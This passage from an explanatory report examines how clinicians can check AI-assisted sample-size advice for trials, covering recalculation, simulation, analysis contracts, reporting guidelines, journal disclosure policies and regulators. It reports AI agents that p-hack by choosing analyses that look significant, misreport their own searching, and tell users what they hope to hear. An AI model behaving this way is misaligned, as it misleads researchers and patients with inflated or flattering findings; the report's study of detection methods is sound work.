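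The judge did not apply this fine distinction entirely consistently. In the same group of 30 responses, the judge also marked 29 as having changed only in tone, a label meant for responses whose conclusion was essentially correct, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The wording was also more extreme than most clinicians would use, with instructions to search "deeply and persistently" for positive signals and to be highly persuasive. Balani and Panda also summarise a February 2026 study by Asher and colleagues, in which AI agents usually, but not always, kept their estimates stable under pressure for significant results.

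The experiment is about interpreting results, but poor design advice makes null results from underpowered trials more common. With 36 patients per group, the blood pressure trial would probably miss a true difference of 5 mmHg. If the observed difference is 3 mmHg, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to 8.5 mmHg, which includes both zero and the 8 mmHg that the planners had hoped for. If an assistant described this as a credible null result, it would lead the clinician to report that the new drug is no better than the standard one, even though her trial was too small to rule out a benefit.

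## Which checks and disclosure rules have been proposed, and would they work?

Validity checks test whether a recommendation fits the study and its inputs before a clinician uses it. Disclosure rules require researchers to report that they used an AI assistant, so that others know to look more closely.

The table applies six checks to three errors from earlier examples: a survival formula with a missing term, a target difference of 8 mmHg that nobody justified, and nurses who each treat patients in only one arm. The entries follow from how each check works, not from an experiment.

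| Check | Missing term | Unjustified 8 mmHg | Overlooked nurses | Can a non-statistician do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second program | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Yes, for simple designs |
| Plausibility of the inputs | Sometimes catches it | Usually misses it | Misses it | Yes |
| Table of Δ and σ | Misses it | Shows how much depends on it | Misses it | Yes |
| Simulation | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it if the program includes nurses | With help |
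| Written assumptions | Misses it | Catches it if the form requires a source | Catches it if the form covers who treats whom | Yes, once an expert has written the form |
| Statistician | Usually catches it | Usually catches it | Usually catches it | No |

### Repeating the calculation

Repeating a sample size calculation in a second program catches wrong formulas and bad arithmetic. For the pancreatic cancer trial that Dobler and colleagues used as a test, ChatGPT usually recommended about 84 patients, while Stata gave 334. A clinician who had never seen the formula could have noticed that gap, but only by using a program separate from the assistant, because nine of the ten chats made nearly the same mistake.

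This check can also raise false alarms. Only 48% of the students in the experiment by Martius and colleagues got every setting right in G\*Power, and a clinician who makes a mistake there may reject a correct answer. A gap of one or two patients, such as 91 versus 92 for the blood pressure trial, is not a concern. If one program gives twice as many patients as the other, she should compare the inputs field by field. One may have treated the data as paired, or one may report the total and the other the number per group.

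No second program will question the inputs themselves.

### Checking whether the inputs make sense

A rougher check needs only a pocket calculator. At 80% power and 5% significance, the multipliers in the formula for comparing two means come to about 16, so the number of patients per group is roughly:

**16 × (σ ÷ Δ)²**

For the blood pressure trial, 12 ÷ 5 is 2.4, its square is 5.76, and 16 times that is about 92. The semaglutide paper reported needing 100 patients per group, but the rule gives about 220, a large enough gap to show that something is wrong.

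The PowerGPT paper contains numbers to practise on. Lu and colleagues give a difference of 1.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a power of 80% as an example request, and separately give a sample size of 102 as an example reply. The difference is three standard deviations, so the two groups would hardly overlap. If one patient were picked at random from each group, the one from the group with higher values would have the higher reading about 98% of the time. Very few patients are needed to tell such groups apart.

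The rule of thumb gives 16 ÷ 9, or about two patients per group, which is too low because the rule is inaccurate for tiny samples. The exact calculation in R gives just over three, which rounds up to four, since three per group would have a power of only 78%. A sample of 102 per group would suit a difference of about 0.2, not 1.5.

The paper uses the two snippets to illustrate format, not as a matched request and result, so they are not evidence that PowerGPT miscalculates. But a user who received 102 for those inputs could tell it was wrong without knowing how a t-test works.

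Checks like this catch inputs that are wrong by a large factor. Suppose a planner uses a published table from an earlier trial with 100 patients per group, and copies the standard error of a mean, 1.2 mmHg, instead of the standard deviation, 12 mmHg. The calculation would give a sample size of one patient per group, which she would recognize as wrong. A smaller error, such as entering a standard deviation of 9 mmHg, would give 51 patients per group, and she would have no reason to doubt it.

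Percentages cause similar problems. In PowerGPT's example of a trial with an 18% event rate, the user specifies an absolute reduction of 4%, to 14%. Without the word "absolute", the assistant could calculate 4% of 18% and plan for a fall to 17.3%, which would require about 44,000 patients per group instead of 1,300. If the assistant restated the assumption as "from 18% to 14%", a clinician could quickly confirm it.

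Experts also miss small inconsistencies. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reprints, as an example of good reporting, a trial that assumed a 55% success rate with standard care and "a 19% increase" to 75%, although 55 plus 19 is 74. Rounding may explain the difference, which hardly affects the sample size, but a program could have flagged it.

PowerGPT already validates inputs such as effect sizes and probabilities, according to the paper by Lu and colleagues. They plan for future versions to identify invalid queries, check that inputs are coherent and guide users step by step, drawing on best practice in the literature. An invalid query might have a power of 120%, and an incoherent one might combine a target difference in mmHg with a standard deviation in another unit.

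Neither check would flag a target of 8 mmHg, because that number is possible. The step-by-step guidance could achieve more if it included a question about who will treat which patients. The published plan isn't that detailed, and Lu and colleagues have not yet reported a test of the new checks.

### Varying the inputs and simulating the trial

Among the details that a protocol should report, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* includes an assessment of how sensitive the sample size is to its inputs. For the blood pressure trial at 80% power, the numbers per group are:

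| | σ = 10 | σ = 12 | σ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 4 | 98 | 142 | 221 |
| Δ = 5 | 63 | 91 | 142 |
| Δ = 6 | 44 | 63 | 98 |

A clinician who can recruit 120 patients per group would have enough in six of the nine cases. She can see which three would require more patients and look harder for evidence about them. The table can't show which case is true, and its numbers are calculated for an ordinary comparison of two independent groups.

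A team that is still unsure of the standard deviation (σ) can plan to check it during the trial. One trial in the CONSORT commentary assumed a σ of 14 points on a scale of hip function. At a planned interim meeting, the data monitoring committee learned that it was 18 and approved an increase from 120 to 214 patients. This corrected an error that checking beforehand could not have found. The protocol has to describe the procedure in advance, though, and a non-statistician would probably need help writing that part.

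Simulation can reveal errors that are hard to see in a formula. A program generates simulated patients, gives each a treatment and a blood pressure reading, applies the planned test, records whether the result is significant, and repeats this several thousand times. The clinician only has to read two numbers. About 5% of the simulated trials should find a difference when the two drugs are set to be equally good, and about 80% should when the new drug is set to be better by 5 mmHg. With 5,000 repetitions, chance will rarely move the first number by more than 0.6 percentage points or the second by more than 1.1.

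In the version of the trial where nurses deliver coaching and each works in only one arm, an ordinary t-test would give false positives about 15% of the time, assuming 18 patients per nurse and an intracluster correlation of 0.05. The simulated false-positive rate would expose the mistake if the program included the nurses. If a clinician forgot to mention them, the simulation would leave them out and show a reassuring rate of 5%.

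### Writing the assumptions down first

Some errors happen because the user never considered what a statistical method requires. Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, describes how AI assistants make these errors easier to commit. Running a method used to require writing code, which forced people to think at least a little about what the method assumed, but now they only have to name the method.

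In one of Ashton's invented cases, a health insurer wants to know whether a care programme has reduced medical costs. An assistant compares the change in costs among members in the programme with the change among other members and reports a significant saving. The output looks the same as that of a sound analysis, but the comparison group comes from a different insurance product, and the data cover only two periods before the programme began, so nobody can tell whether costs in the two groups were already moving apart.

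Ashton's remedy is an "analysis contract", which the team completes before an assistant runs anything. It has three parts:

- The team lists what the method requires of the data. Failing a requirement can stop the analysis, call for extra tests or lead to further requirements.
- The team checks its own data against the list, including where they came from and what others did to them. For the insurer's question, the most important step is to plot costs over time for both groups.
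- The team names one main analysis, states which findings would make it distrust the result, and commits to reporting every version it tries.

Clinical trials already use something similar, the statistical analysis plan. Ashton argues that writing such a plan requires enough expertise to specify the analysis correctly, whereas the contract is meant for teams without a methodologist. The contract should let a non-expert recognise when the data do not support a claim, even if she cannot evaluate every assumption herself.

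The contract is for analyses of existing data, but a clinician could adapt much of it to planning. Before consulting an assistant about the blood pressure trial, she would answer a fixed list of questions. How many readings will each patient have? Will any clinician treat patients in only one arm? Which study did the standard deviation come from, and were its patients similar? Who decided that 5 mmHg is worth detecting? If any clinician will treat patients in only one arm, she would have to stop and choose another analysis. Answering these questions is the only check a non-statistician could do alone that would reliably lead her to consider the nurses.

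However, someone with statistical knowledge has to write the list. Ashton supplies a complete one for a single method applied to insurance claims, and other methods need their own. A department could use one list for two-group trials for years, and writing it would take far less of a statistician's time than reviewing every study.

Ashton developed the framework from composite cases and has not tested it systematically in practice. A user could also defeat it by asking the assistant whether her data meet the requirements, since the assistant may confidently tell her what she hopes to hear. Teams under pressure to produce good news may revise their own commitments. For these reasons, Ashton adds a check from outside the team, which could be a colleague's spot check for routine work or, when more is at stake, a review by a methods expert outside the analyst's reporting line.

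### Making a statistician's review quicker

Supporters of supervised use insist on a statistician because a statistician can ask about things the clinician left out. A clinician can't do this review herself, but she can make it shorter. *Five questions that need answering when considering the design of clinical trials* describes a checklist from Britain's Health Research Authority that covers the aim, design, primary outcome, test, difference sought and rationale for every input. With this information, an independent reviewer should be able to reproduce the sample size and understand the reasons for each assumption.

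With such a page, the statisticians at Davis could probably spend most of a 20-minute appointment on the design instead of the arithmetic. The simpler checks help too. If the clinician has already confirmed the calculation in a second program and made a table of alternatives, the appointment can start with a discussion of the nurses.

### Rerunning the agent

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, propose a more ambitious check for finished analyses. It applies when an AI agent looks at the data, tries several analyses and reports one. If the agent chose that analysis because it looked impressive, the p-value exaggerates the evidence. The researchers gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time.

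An agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of what it found. The method, selective replay, takes advantage of this:

1. Run the agent's final code on many random subsamples of the data and note the p-value in each.
2. Separate the subsamples in which the p-value is as small as the reported one, or smaller, from the rest.
3. Reset the agent and have it repeat the whole task on subsamples from both groups, with its original instructions.
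4. Count how often it chooses the same analysis in each group.

Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03. On subsamples where its analysis gives a p-value of 0.03 or lower, the agent chooses that analysis 80% of the time, and on the others it does so 20% of the time. If there were no real effect, 3% of datasets would give a p-value that low, so the agent would choose the analysis 0.03 × 80% + 0.97 × 20% = 21.8% of the time overall. It is therefore 80 ÷ 21.8, or 3.7, times as likely to choose the analysis when the result is favourable as it would be overall. Multiplying 0.03 by 3.7 gives a corrected p-value of 0.11, which is no longer significant. If the agent chose the analysis equally often in both groups, the corrected p-value would still be 0.03.

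In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to nearly 5%. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, one agent explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant. On a well-known minimum-wage dataset, another agent consistently chose the same analysis. An agent's own account of whether it searched for a good result is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning the agent.

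The method cannot check a plan for a new trial, because it draws subsamples from a dataset and a clinician choosing a sample size doesn't have one. A sample-size recommendation also has no p-value to correct. Even after the trial, selective replay would detect only a preference for favourable results. An agent that always ignored the nurses, whatever the data showed, would pass, because the method assumes that the p-value would be valid if the researchers had fixed the analysis in advance.

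Two other conditions limit its use by non-statisticians. The instructions to the agent must not change in response to the results, which rules out the usual back-and-forth with a chatbot. The agent must also describe its analysis accurately and judge correctly whether two analyses match. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent".

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a safeguard for a different kind of research, in which a language model takes the measurements. A researcher might have a model judge from food diaries whether people ate less after a treatment, and reword the prompt until the results show that they did. Under the proposed protocol, she would publicly register the prompt and settings, then run the study on the first suitable model released afterwards. In two tests with no true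 effect, 74% and 73% of the set-ups that had produced a false finding failed to do so on the next model. The protocol protects against tuning a prompt to get a desired answer, but it would do little for a clinician who asks for a sample size in good faith, because successive models can omit the same term from a formula.

### Guidelines for protocols and trial reports

Reporting guidelines already require most of the information needed to check a sample size. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that every trial protocol should address. Item 19 is "How sample size was determined, including all assumptions supporting the sample size calculation". According to the SPIRIT commentary, this includes the outcome, the values expected in each group and the reasons for them, the significance level, the power, any allowance for missing data and the software.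 If patients share a therapist or clinic, the protocol should also give the average number of patients per cluster and the intracluster correlation.

In one of the commentary's examples, a surgical trial assumed a standard deviation of 0.3 on a quality-of-life score and a target difference of 0.075. The standard deviation is four times the difference, so the rule of thumb gives 16 × 4², or 256 patients per group, close to the protocol's 253 per group (506 in total). The investigators expected to have results for only 60% of patients, which raises the total to 844. Anyone with a calculator can follow this check, whether a statistician or an assistant did the original calculation.

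SPIRIT is also the guideline that comes closest to covering AI advice on design. Under its commentary on item 3a, which concerns contributors to the protocol, researchers should clearly state any use of AI tools "to create content or assist in writing the protocol". This clearly covers a sample size paragraph drafted by an assistant, but it is less clear whether a clinician who wrote the protocol herself must mention a conversation in which the assistant persuaded her to choose a different outcome. The checklist itself lists only names, affiliations and roles, so a team that doesn't read the commentary may not realize that it should disclose AI use.

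CONSORT 2025, which covers reports of finished trials, has a similar item on sample size. According to its commentary, authors should state the source of every quantity, the test, and any formula or software they used. In one example, the investigators name Schoenfeld's method and report needing 106 events. His formula gives 106 for their assumptions, but Freedman's gives 112, so a reader who didn't know which they had used might suspect a mistake. Authors should also explain any difference between the planned sample sizes given in the protocol and the paper.

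The sample size item does not mention AI assistants, but a requirement to give the source of every quantity can reveal that one was used. If an assistant suggested the target difference and nobody found a better basis for it, an honest author would have to name the assistant as the source.

### Journal policies on AI

Medical journals have concentrated on how authors use AI in writing. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, announced a new section on AI in January 2026. According to Journal Metrics, a publishing blog, authors must disclose their use of AI in both the cover letter and the submitted work. ICMJE has since revised its *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2026) again, but the contents list on its website still includes a section called "Use of Artificial Intelligence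 in Publishing", with parts for authors, reviewers and editors. A clinician who used an AI assistant to design her study two years before writing the paper could reasonably conclude that a section on publishing did not apply.

JAMA updated its rules in August 2026. It now requires specific disclosure of AI use, where appropriate, in the acknowledgments, according to RheumNow (2026), a rheumatology news site.

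Policies at two smaller journals show how wording can determine whether authors must disclose AI advice on study design. BCMJ's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Technology* policy covers AI used "in the production of the manuscript", which leaves out design advice. Under the *Use of Artificial Intelligence* policy of PJOHNS, a Philippine journal of ear, nose and throat surgery, authors who use a chatbot for analytical work or to write code must describe this in the abstract and the methods section. They should also provide the full prompt, the time and date, and the tool and its version. A power calculation is plausibly analytical work, although the policy refers to prompts that generated "the research results", which would not include a sample size.

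Medical researchers also have a guideline for reporting AI use, GAMER, which Luo, Tham and colleagues (2025) published as *Reporting guideline for the use of generative artificial intelligence tools*. Experts from 26 countries helped develop its nine items, which include the tool's specifications, the prompting techniques, the tool's role in the study, how the authors verified its content and whether it affected the conclusions. Under the development protocol, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools in Medical Research (GAMER)*, the guideline covers AI used in the study as well as in writing the paper. AI advice on sample size fits under the tool's role in the study, but no item is specific to study design.

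All of these rules except SPIRIT's take effect when a paper is written or submitted, by which time nobody can add patients.

### Regulators

The rules for drug trials focus more on who is responsible. *Reporting of statistical sample size calculations in publications of trials* explains that ICH E9, a 1998 international guideline on trial statistics, requires investigators to plan the sample size, and to document and report that planning with all hypotheses and calculations. ICH E9 also assumes that a suitably qualified and experienced statistician is responsible for a trial's statistical work. Under ICH E6(R3), the 2025 revision of the good clinical practice guideline, sponsors should similarly use qualified people, such as biostatisticians. A company could therefore use an assistant to plan a trial, but would still need someone competent to take responsibility for the result. However, many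 of the small hospital studies that clinicians plan alone never go to a drug regulator.

The US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance in January 2025 on AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft excludes uses such as drafting documents, as long as those uses do not affect patient safety or the reliability of a study's results. It is unclear whether the draft covers a sample size calculated by a chatbot, which is not evidence about the drug but makes the trial less reliable if it is wrong. Even final FDA guidance does not bind companies. One of PowerGPT's developers works at the agency, but the PowerGPT paper carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the agency's views.

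### What a useful disclosure would contain

No single rule requires everything a reviewer would need to check AI advice on design, but a combination of them comes close. The journal policy from PJOHNS supplies the prompt, date and version, GAMER supplies the tool's role and the verification, and SPIRIT supplies the inputs and the reasons for them. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* adds any adjustment for clustering or dropout. For the blood pressure trial, a disclosure might look like this:

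| Detail | Example | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, model version and date | Product and model names, 12 October 2026 | A known fault in that version |
| Prompts and answers | The whole conversation, in an appendix | Facts the user never mentioned |
| Inputs the team supplied, with sources | σ of 12 mmHg from an earlier trial in similar patients; 10% dropout from clinic records | Figures from unsuitable patients |
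| Inputs the assistant suggested | Δ of 5 mmHg, which two cardiologists judged worth detecting | A default with no clinical basis |
| Program that did the calculation | R's `power.t.test`, giving 92 per group, or 103 with dropout | A wrong formula or setting |
| Who verified the answer, and how | A named statistician, who repeated the calculation and asked who treats whom | The absence of any real check |

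The conversation is the most valuable part to disclose, because only the prompts show what the assistant was not told. A statistician who reads that "nurses will deliver the coaching" and finds no further mention of nurses can see the problem immediately, but she could not see it from a statement that the team used an assistant for the sample size. The team would have to remove any patient details before publishing the conversation.

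Knowing the model version is of limited use, because a reader can't confirm the original answer by asking the same model again when it may answer differently. She can, however, recalculate the sample size from the inputs.

*Vitamin D and calcium status in pre-eclampsia and pregnancy-induced hypertension* includes a disclosure under GAMER that names the two AI assistants used, with model versions and release months. The authors list the tasks, such as structuring statistical queries and checking that numbers were consistent, and report repeating all the calculations in R and SPSS. This is much better than a bare mention of ChatGPT, but the disclosure omits the prompts, so a reader can't tell whether the assistants influenced the choice of any test.

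### How often authors comply

Few authors disclose their use of AI. Ashton cites a 2026 study by He and Bu, which covered 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had adopted a policy on AI, but only 0.1% of the papers published after 2023 explicitly disclosed its use. AI use grew about as much in journals with a policy as in those without one.

Disclosure seems to be more common at submission. The blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted a report on two studies of medical journals, one of which covered more than 105,000 manuscripts. Authors disclosed AI use in 3.3% of submissions to the JAMA Network and 5.7% of those to BMJ journals. The report describes these figures as probable underestimates. At the JAMA Network, the most common use was correcting or refining language (68% of cases). By contrast, 44 of the 69 biostatisticians in the survey by Grambow and colleagues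 used AI assistants at work, although not all of that use would need disclosing.

Authors don't fully comply with older and simpler rules either. The SPIRIT commentary cites two samples of unpublished protocols from 2016, in which only 11% and 17% of protocols named their contributors. Ethics committees reading the others could not tell whether a statistician had been involved. A review of studies that compared protocols with published papers found sample size discrepancies in 26% to 44% of cases.

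### Why disclosure alone corrects nothing

If the clinician accepts 36 patients per group and her protocol reports that an assistant calculated the number, the trial is still too small. The disclosure helps only if somebody reads it before recruitment, has the inputs, recognises that 8 mmHg is too optimistic and makes the team change that assumption. Even with the full protocol, the Dutch ethics committee that Jansen and colleagues studied rarely asked investigators to justify their assumptions.

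A protocol with complete inputs and no mention of AI is safer than one that names the assistant and omits the inputs, because a reviewer can redo the calculations. Without the inputs, she knows only that there might be a problem, which is true of any protocol. Disclosure could be more useful if ethics committees attached a consequence to it. For example, if an assistant suggested an input and no statistician had checked it, the committee could require a statistician's review before approving the trial. That would direct scarce statisticians to the studies that need them most, but it would also give researchers a reason to hide their use of the assistant.

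Reliable disclosures would still help researchers compare error rates in trials planned with and without AI assistants. But the few authors who now voluntarily disclose AI use are probably more careful than the rest, so a comparison based on their papers would make AI advice look safer than it is.
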